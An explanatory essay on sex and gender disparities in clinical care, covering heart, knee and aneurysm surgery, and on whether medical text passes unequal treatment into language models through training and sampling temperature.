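# Gender disparities in clinical care and whether medical text carries them into language models

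## Unequal care, real sex differences, and how a model learns from text

Gender disparities in clinical care are differences in the treatment of women and men that medical need, suitability for the treatment and patient preference do not explain. Researchers have reported them in surgery, psychiatric assessment, organ transplantation and intensive care, mostly to the disadvantage of women but sometimes of men. Large language models learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, including medical text. Many researchers argue that journals, textbooks and clinical notes record unequal care, and that models trained on them reproduce it. This transmission argument depends on four separate claims, any of which could be false: some of the differences in care are unjustified, medical text records them, models learn them from the text, and the models' answers show them.

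Sex refers to biological traits, and gender to social role and identity. The distinction matters for explaining a difference in care, because the width of a woman's arteries and a doctor's expectations of women are separate causes. Researchers can rarely separate sex from gender, though, because most have only the word "male" or "female" from the patient's record.

### When a gap in care is a disparity

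In an invented example, two hospitals each see 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same heart condition. In both, surgeons operate on 560 of the men and 380 of the women, a raw gap of 18 percentage points. The hospitals' figures differ only when the patients are grouped by how ill they were.

| Patients who had an operation | Men, severe | Men, mild | Women, severe | Women, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
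| Hospital A | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 348 of 600 (58%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |

At Hospital A the women had milder disease, and the gap disappears when we compare patients of equal severity. At Hospital B men and women were equally ill, and the gap remains: 22 points among severe cases and 12 among mild ones, which averages out to the same 18. Only Hospital B may have a disparity, and even there factors other than severity could matter. For example, more of the women might have declined the operation.

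Real data can look like either hospital. *Contemporary Data on Sex Differences in Coronary Angiography Findings* (Zhou, von Koch and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,883 Swedish patients who had a first X-ray examination of the heart's arteries because doctors suspected a heart attack or the threat of one. Among them, 40.9% of the women and 17.2% of the men had no significant narrowing. When there was a narrowing, doctors reopened or bypassed the artery in 82.4% of women and 81.3% of men. If nobody without a narrowing had the procedure, roughly 49% of all the women examined had it, compared with 67% of the men. Differences in disease account for essentially all of that gap.

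Western Denmark looked more like Hospital B. Among patients with a significant narrowing, 79.4% of women and 86.5% of men had the procedure, and a gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, weight, kidney disease, smoking and several other factors. But they did not account for the number of narrowed arteries, and in the Swedish data 51.2% of women with narrowings had only one, compared with 43.2% of men. After adjustment, the Danish women with narrowed arteries were also no more likely than the men to die within a year. So some or all of the Danish gap may be a disparity.

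### Reading an adjusted ratio

Most clinical studies report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In both invented hospitals, the men's odds of an operation are 560 to 440, or 1.27, and the women's are 380 to 620, or 0.61. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 0.48. An adjusted odds ratio compares men and women who are alike on whatever the researchers measured. Adjusted for severity, the odds ratio is 1.0 at Hospital A, meaning no difference, and about 0.35 at Hospital B.

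Severely ill women at Hospital B had a 58% chance of an operation, against 80% for the men. The women's chance was therefore nearly three quarters of the men's, although the odds ratio of 0.35 is easily misread as meaning about a third. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in this way whenever the event is common. Adjustment can also change them for purely arithmetical reasons. At Hospital B, it moved the ratio from 0.48 to 0.35 even though men and women there were equally ill. Researchers usually report each ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes 1, the study has not established a difference.

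When timing matters, as with getting an organ from a waiting list, researchers use a hazard ratio, which compares how fast an event happens among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for women would mean that, on any given day, women still on the list receive an organ at four fifths of the rate of men still on it. *Sex-Based Differences and Outcomes in Unselected Patients Undergoing Coronary Angiography* covered 7,691 patients at one institution. Within three years, 22.4% of the men and 20.3% of the women returned to hospital with heart failure, a hazard ratio of 1.127 for men. The difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients' other characteristics.

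Researchers can adjust only for what was recorded, and the record may leave out a patient's frailty, her reluctance, or the way she described her pain. The recorded information may also be skewed. *Unequal Relief*, a study of emergency patients with acute heart disease, found that staff were less likely to class women as highly urgent. After adjustment for urgency, men still had higher odds of receiving morphine, though not fentanyl, another opioid. If staff underrated the women's urgency, adjusting for it counts part of the disparity as medical need and brings the odds ratio too close to 1. Studies of records can therefore overstate or understate a disparity.

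### Experiments with invented patients

A matched vignette avoids this problem. It is a written patient case in two versions that differ only in the patient's sex. Researchers give one version to some doctors and the other to the rest, so a consistent difference in the answers comes from the patient's sex. Researchers can also have male and female actors follow the same script, which is more realistic but less controlled because the actors differ in more than their sex.

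Risberg, Johansson and Hamberg (2009), in *A theoretical model for analysing gender bias in medicine*, describe a study of their own in which 289 Swedish doctors in specialist training answered national exam questions about a patient with irritable bowel syndrome. The patient was presented as either a man or a woman. The doctors proposed more X-rays of the colon for the man, and more tranquillisers and lifestyle advice for the woman. The review *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* covers nine studies, most of which used actors, mannequins or written cases. In eight of the nine, researchers concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived the patient's pain. The exception used a video of a child having blood taken, with a boy's or a girl's name attached.

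These experiments are limited because doctors respond to vignettes instead of treating patients. Their answers are evidence of how they reason, but weaker evidence of what happens on a ward at night. A vignette also doesn't settle whether the patient's sex should have changed the decision, and sometimes it should.

### Assuming a difference, assuming sameness

Ruiz and Verbrugge gave this point its usual form in 1997. They wrote that gender bias can arise from "assuming equality where there are genuine differences" or from assuming differences where none may exist. The Swedish exam is an example of the second, because doctors treated men and women with irritable bowel syndrome differently although Sweden had no recommendation to do so.

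The opposite mistake shows up in the blood test for heart attacks. Injured heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, and doctors look for a level above the 99th percentile of healthy people, which is lower in women than in men. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint statement by European and American heart associations, using a single threshold for everyone risks missing heart injury in women. *Using higher cut-off values to diagnose acute myocardial infarction* cites a study of 48,282 patients in which separate thresholds raised the detection of heart injury by 42% in women and 6% in men. Better detection does not necessarily improve outcomes. *High-Sensitivity Troponin*, a review, notes that separate cut-offs for the change between two troponin tests performed well but had no significant effect on treatment or prognosis.

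Separate limits for men and women help women in troponin tests but harm them in tests of ferritin, the protein that stores iron. Many laboratories have set the minimum normal ferritin level lower for women than for men. Ruiz Cantero, in *A framework for the Analysis of Gender Bias*, gives this as an example of a difference wrongly accepted as normal. *Iron deficiency without anemia* reports that doctors diagnosed and treated iron deficiency better after a single limit of 30 nanograms per millilitre replaced separate limits of 10 for women and 22 for men. Since separate limits are sometimes better, a language model that gives a man and a woman identical advice may be wrong.

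Risberg and her co-authors accept the two-way account but think it confuses two questions, whether men and women differ biologically and whether they are equal in society. A doctor can therefore be right about the biology and still overlook discrimination. They also warn that knowledge can cause bias. Doctors who learn that a condition differs between the sexes on average may apply that average to an individual patient, although individual women often differ from each other by more than the average woman differs from the average man. Ruiz Cantero, in *Medicine*, a guide for university teachers, writes that medicine tends to assume mistakenly that the sexes are alike in physical illness and different in emotional health.

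### How often studies of real patients find a gap

*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, PLOS ONE, September 2026) is the broadest recent count. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without combining its results into a single estimate. Veenhuizen and O’Malley searched two medical databases for studies in English from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of real male and female patients, excluding studies of simulated patients and therefore vignettes. From 1,112 search results, they kept 41 papers and found 551 on the opportunities of health professionals. Of the 41, 26 came from the United States and 15 concerned the heart and circulation.

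Thirty-eight of the papers were retrospective case series, which use existing records, and 33 of those found a statistically significant difference in treatment. Twenty-nine of the 38 used a multivariate analysis, which adjusts for several factors at once, and 25 of these found a difference. Eight of the nine unadjusted studies also found one, so a gap appeared about as often with adjustment as without. Most commonly, women received fewer invasive procedures and, when doctors treated them with drugs instead, were less likely to get the recommended ones. However, women with dementia were more likely than men to receive medication for it, and studies of diabetes care mostly found no gap.

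These counts give little information about how large or how unjust the differences are. In a tally of significant results, a trivial gap in a huge database counts as much as a wide one. The review's tables list both an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.96 for getting a permanent access point for dialysis and an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 for a procedure to reopen heart arteries as reduced care for women. Thirteen of the 38 case series did not describe the patients' other illnesses. The review summarizes findings on heart disease, dementia, vaccination and the size of breathing tubes together in words, with no pooled figure. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings more readily than null ones, may also have inflated the share. The search could have added to this because its terms included "gender bias", "sex disparities" and "gender inequality", which are less likely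 to appear in a paper reporting equal treatment.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley say they cannot determine whether inequity or something else caused the pattern. Their review is good evidence that differences in treatment are common, but much weaker evidence that those differences are disparities.

### How a language model learns from text

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict words across a very large body of text. A program first splits the text into words and pieces of words. The model represents each one with a long list of numbers, called a word embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "physician" is close to "doctor". To predict the next word, the model passes the embeddings of the preceding words through many layers of arithmetic, which produce a raw score, called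 a logit, for every possible next word. The program converts the logits to probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. It then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of words.

Training pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Suppose a model learns from Hospital B's notes, each of which gives the patient's sex and severity and ends in either "operated" or "discharged". For a severely ill man, "operated" follows 80% of the time, so its logit should settle about 1.39 above the logit for "discharged" (the natural logarithm of 80/20). For a severely ill woman, the margin should be about 0.32. The margins differ by 1.06, which is the negative logarithm of the odds ratio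 of 0.35. In principle, then, a gap in care and a gap in a model's logits can be measured on the same scale.

If the model is trained on Hospital A's notes, and the doctors there never recorded severity, it will learn 56% for men and 38% for women, although no surgeon there treated a woman differently from an equally ill man. Pre-training does not adjust for information missing from the text. Real medical text is messier, and a model's prediction about one patient draws on everything else it has read, so such an exact match is unlikely outside an invented example.

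Co-occurrence is a cruder measure that describes the text instead of the model. It is how often two words, such as the name of a disease and "women", appear near each other in a collection of text, for example within ten words. Researchers like it because counting is easy and because a model trained on the text tends to give a word higher probability near words it often appeared with. But the count doesn't reflect meaning, so "common in women" and "rare in women" each add one to it.

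Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as medical abstracts or a hospital's notes. It can use the same procedure as the original training, and it shifts the model's probabilities towards the new text. Post-training comes later and usually aims instead to produce answers that score well. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, and on ratings from people or other programs. Because a highly rated answer doesn't necessarily match the patterns in the text, post-training can suppress an association the model learned earlier, or introduce one that comes from the raters rather than the text.

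## Three views on whether medical text passes unequal care to models

The model in the invented hospital learned only from the notes, so the surgeons' decisions directly shaped its probabilities. Commercial models learn from journals, textbooks, forums and news sites, and developers then train them further. Many researchers think medical text still passes unequal care to these models. Others argue that much of the difference between men's and women's care reflects biology, case mix (how ill patients are and what other conditions they have) or patients' own choices, so a model that ignored sex would be less accurate. A third group accepts that models treat men and women differently but thinks nobody has traced the difference to medical literature.

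### From unequal care to unequal advice

Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, state the transmission argument as a conditional. If the abstracts in PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, contain gendered stereotypes, then a model fine-tuned on them might suggest biased diagnoses. Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

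1. Doctors give women and men with comparable needs different care, and some of the difference has no medical justification.
2. Doctors and researchers write that care down in notes, case reports and articles, often without the reasons for it, so the text links a patient's sex to a treatment.
3. A model trained on the text learns the link, because knowing it helps the model predict the next word.
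4. The model applies the link to new patients and gives women and men different advice.

The third step has the strongest theoretical basis, since training rewards a model for learning any regularity in the text, fair or unfair. The second step is less certain because, if a note records that the patient refused surgery, a model can learn to associate having no operation with refusal rather than with sex.

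Schaefer and Roberts claim that training can make bias worse than it was in the text. They rely on the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that models trained on biased text can amplify social stereotypes. That paper is mainly about huge collections of text scraped from the web, so it supports the general mechanism but isn't evidence about medical journals in particular.

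The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) adds a feedback loop, in which biased output becomes part of the next model's training data. In a hospital, this could happen if doctors accept a model's draft notes and a later model trains on them. The gap could then persist after doctors had stopped treating men and women differently. The institute also argues that bias is harder to detect when a system presents its output as objective.

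Journalists have made the same connection from clinical evidence alone. Sandle (2026), in *Women receive less active medical treatment than men*, takes Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review of patient care as a warning that health systems could reproduce historical inequalities digitally. But the review covers only disparities in care and does not test any language model.

A related worry is that medical text contains too little evidence about women. Veenhuizen and O'Malley note that too few women take part in clinical trials, which skews the evidence behind treatment guidelines towards men. *Ultrasound in Women's Health*, a review, argues that AI models inherit this male-centred data and so risk misdiagnosing women. The Patient Safety Commissioner for England's *One size fits no one* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the evidence that shapes women's care, but calls AI an enormous opportunity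 to do things differently. Missing data would probably cause a different problem from unequal decisions. A model that has learned from unequal decisions recommends less treatment for women than for equally ill men, whereas a model that has learned from too few women makes more mistakes about them, recommending too much treatment or too little. Equal recommendation rates for equally ill men and women would rule out the first problem but not the second.

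### How a model can widen a gap, or close it

Suppose a hospital's notes cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally ill, and doctors recommended surgery for 60% of the men and 45% of the women. A model that learns these frequencies exactly will give "surgery" a probability of 60% for a man and 45% for a woman. If it then picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, it will recommend surgery at the same rates as the doctors did, and the 15-percentage-point gap will remain.

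Developers can make a model favour its likelier answers more strongly by dividing the logits by a number below 1, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the men, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, so the probability of surgery rises from 60% to 69% after rescaling. For the women, 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.2025 and 0.3025, so it falls from 45% to 40%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives the likeliest answer, which is surgery for the men and no surgery for the women.

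| How the model chooses | Men recommended surgery | Women recommended surgery | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the notes (temperature 1) | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 40% | 29 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 31% | 53 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The gap grows this much because 60% and 45% fall on opposite sides of 50%. At Hospital B, both rates for severe cases (80% for men and 58% for women) were above 50%, so a model that always gave the most likely answer would recommend surgery for all those patients, and the gap would disappear. It would also disappear for mild cases, where the rates were 20% and 8%, because the model would recommend surgery for nobody. The same unequal notes can therefore produce a model that looks fair or extremely unfair, depending on the temperature setting. A researcher who asks a model each question once,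 at a low temperature, could find a total gap where the notes contain a modest one, or no gap where the notes contain one of 22 points.

The frequencies also don't show which patients got the right care. If only 45% of these patients needed surgery, the doctors operated on too many men and didn't undertreat either sex on average.

### The citations behind the claim about care

Schaefer and Roberts support the first step with one sentence, which lists surgery, psychiatry, kidney transplantation and intensive care as areas where researchers have already highlighted gender biases and their effects. They cite five works together at the end of the sentence, but these works match the four areas poorly.

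The citation for surgery, *The unspoken reality of gender bias in surgery* (Lim, Wong and colleagues, 2021), is a qualitative systematic review that appears to be about women's experiences as surgeons, not about how surgeons treat women who are ill. Even if it covered patients, it could not establish how often women miss out on an operation that equally ill men get, because qualitative studies gather people's accounts and do not measure rates.

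The kidney citation is more relevant. Van Daal and colleagues (2020) wrote about sex and gender bias in kidney transplantation, but their purpose was to ask what 3D bioprinting, the printing of tissue from living cells, would mean for personalized medicine. Merdji and colleagues (2023) reviewed sex and gender differences in intensive care, so that citation matches its field. The other two are not about a single field of medicine. Ruiz and Verbrugge (1997) gave a general account of two opposite kinds of bias, and Omar and colleagues (2024) reviewed disparities in medical language models. None of the five citations is about psychiatry.

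The mismatch over surgery is an easy mistake to make, because researchers have published much more on the careers of health professionals than on the treatment of patients. When Veenhuizen and O'Malley screened their search results, they most often rejected papers for being about professionals. The mismatch is also less odd in context, because Schaefer and Roberts were studying how medical abstracts refer to doctors and nurses.

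These gaps weaken the sentence as evidence that surgeons and psychiatrists treat women and men unequally, but they don't show that the care is equal. Veenhuizen and O'Malley's 41 papers provide better evidence, with four on surgery, three on transplants and three on psychiatry, all comparing real patients, though none of their groups is intensive care. The other three steps of the argument don't depend on the sentence.

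A bigger problem for Schaefer and Roberts's argument that medical text passes unequal care to models is that their method does not address how the text describes patients' treatment. They made pronouns gender-neutral for people in medical occupations but deliberately left patients' pronouns unchanged, since a patient's sex can matter medically. If descriptions of unequal treatment carry it into models, their method would not remove them. They argue that excluding women from descriptions of doctors can itself distort decisions about patients, but they leave the effect on care for future work to measure.

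### Biology, case mix and patient choice

Treating men and women differently may be good care. In the Swedish heart data, for example, the gap in procedures came from differences in disease. People who favour this explanation can also point to results in Veenhuizen and O'Malley. In one study of Parkinson's disease, doctors were more likely to refer men than women for deep brain stimulation, which uses an implanted device to ease symptoms. Among the patients referred, there was no significant difference in how many men and women had the operation, and women who did not have it were more likely than men to have turned it down themselves. Data from a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke showed no significant difference in treatment between men and women. In Chile, researchers compared waiting times for sixteen conditions. After adjustment, they found no significant difference for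 nine, while women waited longer for five and men for two.

The Parkinson's study supports both sides. Women's preferences explain some of what happened after referral, but they don't obviously explain why fewer women were referred. Some women may have told their doctors early on that they did not want brain surgery, and some doctors may have assumed it without asking.

On this view, a patient's sex is useful information for a model. In a group with equal numbers of men and women and the Swedish rates of finding no significant narrowing (40.9% for women and 17.2% for men), a model that ignored sex and knew nothing else about the patients would put the chance at about 29% for everyone, which is 12 points too low for the women and 12 too high for the men. A model that also knew each patient's age, symptoms and test results would lose less accuracy by ignoring sex, but it might still lose some.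 The Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR, 2026) told the US health department in a public comment that AI could help explain how sex affects the way diseases appear and progress. That supports paying attention to sex, but it doesn't commit SWHR to the view that present care is fair.

But "less accurate" can mean worse at predicting what doctors decided or worse at judging what patients need. In the notes where doctors recommended surgery for 60% of men and 45% of equally ill women, a model that knows the patient's sex and always gives the most likely answer will match the doctors' decision for 60% of men and 55% of women, or 57.5% overall. A model that ignores sex learns a combined rate of 52.5%, recommends surgery for everyone, and matches the doctors for 60% of men and 45% of women, or 52.5% overall. A developer who scored models against past decisions would pick the model that uses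 sex because it is 5 points more accurate, even though it never recommends surgery for a woman.

The case for using a patient's sex is strong when a model estimates something about the body, such as whether an artery has narrowed. It is much weaker when the model learns to imitate doctors' decisions, because accuracy then means agreement with what the doctors did. Medical text contains both statements about the body and records of decisions, often in the same sentence, and training a model to predict words does not inherently distinguish between them.

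Critics also doubt that recorded sex cleanly measures biology. *Sex in the medical machine* examines three algorithmic approaches to Alzheimer's disease that separate patients by sex. It argues that people tend to read a sex category in a model as a biological cause, even when its designers meant it only as a predictor, and that this hides social factors. In *Sex Trouble*, Delano (2023) summarizes a paper written with Kendra Albert on models that use electronic health records. Delano accepts that considering sex and gender may improve care, especially for transgender people, but says that researchers often make wrong assumptions about both, which limits how well their models perform. The studies of patients have the same weakness, since all the papers that Veenhuizen and O'Malley collected appear to rely on the sex entered in official records, and none commented on patients' gender or included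 intersex patients.

### Skews without a known source

A model could also recommend surgery more often for men without having learned to do so from doctors' notes or journals. It could have learned this from forum posts or news stories. Post-training could have introduced the difference, for example if the people rating answers preferred reassuring ones for women and decisive ones for men. The prompts could also cause it, if the women's cases mentioned anxiety or family duties and the men's did not. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell these explanations apart.

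Medical papers are a small part of a large model's training data, but their share is a poor guide to their influence. The collection that Schaefer and Roberts started from held about 29 million abstracts, covering 1965 to mid-2018. At an assumed 200 words each, that is roughly 6 billion words, or 0.6% of a training set of a trillion words. When someone asks a model about chest pain, though, its answer depends most on the training text about chest pain, and much of that is medical. The small share also matters less for a model that a developer has fine-tuned on a hospital's notes, because the clinical text comes last in training and can have far more influence than its size suggests.

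Hafner, an Oxford researcher who studied gender in language models with Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher, describes the training data as billions of sentences from very different places. One of her examples is a health website's statement that women are more likely to experience chronic pain. A health website may be summarizing journal articles, so a model can learn a claim from the medical literature without being trained on the articles themselves. Showing that the literature was not responsible would require ruling out this indirect route as well.

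Hafner also notes that early language models answered questions about women with misogynistic stereotypes, whereas modern ones refuse to answer. This suggests that developers can change a model's answers a great deal after pre-training, but the associations may remain, and Hafner asks whether removing the worst of them is enough. The study audited 16 models, and Oxford Internet Institute's *AI’s limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk* explains why its findings could matter in medicine. A model that rigidly links "woman" with "uterus" or "oestrogen" could give bad advice to a transgender woman, or to a woman who has had a hysterectomy. The researchers base this warning on how models represent gender, not on a measured effect on patients. A model could also learn the link too rigidly without any doctor having treated anyone unfairly, because text about the uterus really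 is mostly about women.

A system's design can also disadvantage women. AlgorithmWatch's *(When) Will AI Improve Women's Health?* (2025) quotes Jessica Morley, a researcher at Yale, on automated triage systems that decide who sees a general practitioner. Morley says that a woman with excruciating period pain may never get past the system unless she triggers its red flags. If the flags depend on particular words and women tend to describe their pain differently, women will lose out even if every text used to build the system was fair.

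The remedy for a skew depends on its origin. Schaefer and Roberts want developers to correct the text before training, which makes sense if the text is the cause. If raters introduced the skew, developers would have to change the raters' instructions, and editing 29 million abstracts would achieve little. If the triage rules are at fault, retraining the model might change nothing.

### The four questions that divide the views

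The three views are not complete rivals. A person could think that most of the gap in heart procedures is justified, that the gap in some other treatment is not, and that the source of any particular model's skew is unknown. They conflict over four questions, which correspond to the steps of the transmission argument:

1. **Are the differences in care unjustified?** The transmission argument needs at least some of them to be. People who point to biology, case mix and choice expect the gaps to shrink towards nothing as researchers measure severity and preferences better. The evidence may well differ between surgery, psychiatry, transplantation and intensive care.
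2. **Does medical text carry the differences?** Unequal care could leave little trace in journals and a strong one in clinical notes. It also matters whether the text includes the reasons for a decision, since a model can't take account of a refusal or a complication that nobody wrote down.
3. **Do models absorb them from that text?** A match between a pattern in the literature and a pattern in a model is weak evidence, because both could come from the wider culture. It would be stronger evidence if researchers trained otherwise identical models on different medical text and the models then differed in the way the text did.
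4. **Do the models' answers show them?** If unequal care has passed through, models should recommend less for women in the same places where doctors do, and less for men where men are at a disadvantage. If models have learned only real differences in disease, their answers should vary with sex where the medicine does and nowhere else. Skews that come from raters or prompts need not follow either pattern, and could change direction from one model to the next.

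## Differences between men and women in surgical care

Operations are easy to count, and the most common gap Veenhuizen and O'Malley found was that women had fewer invasive procedures than men. Doctors might offer women surgery less often than they offer it to equally ill men, and women might do worse after an operation. Worse results can be a sign of a disparity in care, but they may also come from anatomy.

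### A man and a woman with the same arthritis

Borkhoff, Hawker and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of patients' sex on physicians' recommendations for total knee arthroplasty*, sent a man and a woman to the same 71 doctors in Ontario. Both had moderate knee osteoarthritis, which two orthopaedic surgeons had judged equally severe. They memorized the same script, which covered their pain, sleep and medicines and made clear that other treatments had failed. Each brought X-rays of their own knees. If a doctor had not raised surgery by the end of the visit, the patient asked about a knee replacement. The doctors did not know that the study was about patients' sex, and they recognized a planted patient in only 3 of 134 visits.

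After four surgeons withdrew their data, 38 family doctors and 29 surgeons remained. Of these 67 doctors, 67% recommended a knee replacement to the man and 33% to the woman, while 42% recommended it only to the man and 8% only to the woman. The odds of a recommendation were 4.2 times as high for the man (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.3). The odds ratio was 2 among family doctors and 22 among surgeons, though the surgeons' confidence interval was wide (6.4 to 76) because there were so few of them. In earlier surveys, more than 93% of such doctors had said that a patient's sex did not affect these decisions.

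The design rules out most of the usual explanations, since both patients had the same illness, history and apparent wishes. More than 90% of the surgeons thought at least one of the two should have the operation, which suggests that the doctors undertreated the woman rather than overtreating the man.

The study's weakness is that its 67 doctors saw only one male and one female patient, so the confidence interval accounts for variation among doctors but not among patients. If the man was more persuasive, or his X-rays looked slightly worse, every doctor met the same difference, and adding more doctors would only have measured its effect more precisely. Borkhoff and colleagues trained both patients for 21 hours and secretly filmed them to check that they kept to the script, which makes a large accidental difference unlikely. They also point out that women tend to describe symptoms as a story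 and men as a list of facts, which may have affected the doctors. That would still be a failure of care, because both patients' knees were in the same condition. Repeating the study with a dozen men and a dozen women as patients would give much more convincing evidence.

### Referral and patients' own wishes

*Patient gender does not influence referral to an orthopaedic surgeon* (Robarts, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a later Ontario study, found almost no gap in referrals to surgeons. It covered 511 women and 304 men whom doctors had sent to a specialist centre with hip or knee arthritis. Physiotherapists and an occupational therapist with advanced training examined the patients and decided who should see a surgeon, using a severity score out of 8 based on pain, tests of movement and X-rays. They referred 75% of the women and 79% of the men. After adjustment for the score, the gap was 2 percentage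 points, with a confidence interval from 7 points in the men's favour to 2 in the women's.

The two studies can both be right. A scoring system leaves less room for a doctor's impression of the patient, and the staff at the centre had more time for each visit. Robarts and colleagues also saw only people whom another doctor had already referred, so they would have missed any women who were never referred. *Determinants of demand for total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a review, reports that in 40 general practices in south-west England, women were less likely than men to be referred for a hip replacement, even after adjustment for how willing they were to have one.

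Patients' wishes mattered in Ontario. Of those offered an appointment with a surgeon, 88% of the women and 93% of the men accepted. Neither this gap nor the gap in referrals was statistically significant on its own, but together they mean that about 66% of the women and 74% of the men agreed to see a surgeon. Among those who declined, women were more likely than men to prefer other treatments (41% against 10%) and to fear surgery (22% against 5%). Only about 20 men declined, so these percentages are rough.

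A patient's choice depends partly on what the doctor has explained. *Influence of Patients' Gender on Informed Decision Making Regarding Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2013) reports on the same visits by the man and the woman with arthritic knees. Doctors covered an average of 1.2 fewer elements of an informed decision with the woman, even after adjustment for whether they recommended surgery. Some women who prefer to avoid an operation may therefore have heard less about its benefits.

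Late referral can also sustain itself. Borkhoff and colleagues suggest that doctors may believe women benefit less from a new knee because women typically have the operation at a later stage, when results are worse. That belief would then cause further delay. *Sex does not clinically influence the functional outcome of total knee arthroplasty* gives some reason to doubt that women benefit less. The women in that study had more pain and worse function than the men before surgery, but a year later sex made no clinically important difference to how well the knee worked, though women were less satisfied with their pain relief.

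### Bypass surgery

Women die more often than men after a coronary bypass, in which a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a narrowed heart artery. *Coronary artery surgery outcome differences by sex* (Rizvanovic, Arnreiter and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including a US registry of 1,297,204 patients who had the operation between 2011 and 2020. Around the time of surgery, 2.8% of the women and 1.7% of the men died, and the gap did not narrow significantly over the decade. In an analysis of 1,042,506 patients from the same registry, women's odds of dying within 30 days were 1.68 times men's before adjustment for factors such as age and other illnesses, and 1.26 times men's after it. These factors therefore explain more than half of the excess.

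Two recent European studies paired each woman with a man of similar age and medical history. *Worse risk profile, number of grafts and hospital death* (Dixon, Di Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 years of operations at one hospital in Bristol. *Sex-related differences in single- and multi-arterial coronary artery bypass grafting* (Beukers, Daeter and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dutch national heart registry and included 51,137 patients before matching.

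| Study | Matched pairs | Women who died in hospital | Men who died in hospital | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 2,573 | 57 (2.2%) | 33 (1.3%) | 1.74 |
| Beukers and colleagues | 7,418 | 82 (1.1%) | 69 (0.9%) | about 1.2, not significant |

The difference disappeared in the longer term. Matched women and men in Bristol survived equally well over 20 years, and the adjusted hazard ratio for death among all the Dutch patients was 0.95 for women, with a confidence interval that included 1. Men did worse on some outcomes. Bristol surgeons reoperated for bleeding on 3.5% of men and 2.5% of women, and Dutch surgeons reopened the chest in 4.6% of men and 3.1% of women.

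Neither study matched patients on artery width, which may be the most important omission. Women's heart arteries are narrower on average, and grafts to narrow arteries are harder to sew and more likely to clot. In one study that Rizvanovic and colleagues describe, surgeons measured the main artery at the front of the heart during the operation. It averaged 1.81 mm in women and 2.04 mm in men. Among patients whose artery measured 1 mm, 15.8% died in hospital, compared with 1.5% of those with arteries of 2.5 mm or more. An older study adjusted for body size and artery diameter and found that sex no longer significantly predicted death. Anatomy could therefore explain much of the remaining gap.

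Late presentation differs from the other causes because the delay may itself be a disparity. Women with heart disease report breathlessness or fatigue more often than men do, and doctors can mistake these symptoms for something else. In Bristol, 48% of the women and 39% of the men had reached the two most severe grades of angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed arteries. Adjusting for angina at the time of surgery allows a fair judgment of the surgeons, but it hides what happened in the years before the patient met them.

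Surgeons also operate differently on women. Arteries tend to make more durable grafts than veins, and more than one arterial graft was used in 26.2% of the Dutch men but 18.8% of the women. After adjustment, the women's odds of receiving more than one were 0.77 times the men's. Height may explain this. Among patients aged 70 or younger, each extra centimetre raised the odds by about 2% in both sexes. If the men were 13 cm taller on average, that alone would make the women's odds about a quarter lower, close to the observed gap. The adjustment would not have removed this effect, because it classed patients as tall or short relative to their own sex.

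So Dutch surgeons may have been responding to patients' size, probably because they expect small patients to have small vessels. It is less clear whether they were right. They took about 15 minutes per graft connection in both sexes, which is some evidence against the view that women's operations are much harder. Patients with several arterial grafts also had a 25% lower risk of death regardless of sex, although surgeons tended to choose healthier patients for these grafts. ROMA: Women, an ongoing randomized trial, compares one arterial graft with several in women and should separate the effect of the grafts from that of patient selection.

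### When the same threshold is worse for women

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery that is usually fatal if it bursts. Because repairing one is also dangerous, surgeons generally monitor small aneurysms with scans and operate when they reach a set diameter. The traditional threshold of 5.5 cm is based mainly on two randomized trials, in which repairing smaller aneurysms early did not save lives overall. Only about 17% of the 1,090 patients in the UK Small Aneurysm Trial were women. In the American trial, conducted in veterans' hospitals, fewer than 1% of the 1,136 patients were women.

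A woman's aorta is normally a few millimetres narrower than a man's. If a man's aorta measures 2.0 cm and a woman's 1.7 cm, a 5.5 cm aneurysm is 2.75 times his normal width and 3.2 times hers. Her aneurysm would reach 2.75 times her normal width at about 4.7 cm. Women's aneurysms also rupture more often at a given diameter. In the long-term follow-up of the UK trial, ruptures caused 14% of the women's deaths and 5% of the men's.

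A hospital that repairs every aneurysm at 5.5 cm uses the same threshold for men and women, but women face a higher risk of rupture before surgery. A researcher who adjusted for diameter would find an odds ratio of 1 and might conclude that no disparity exists.

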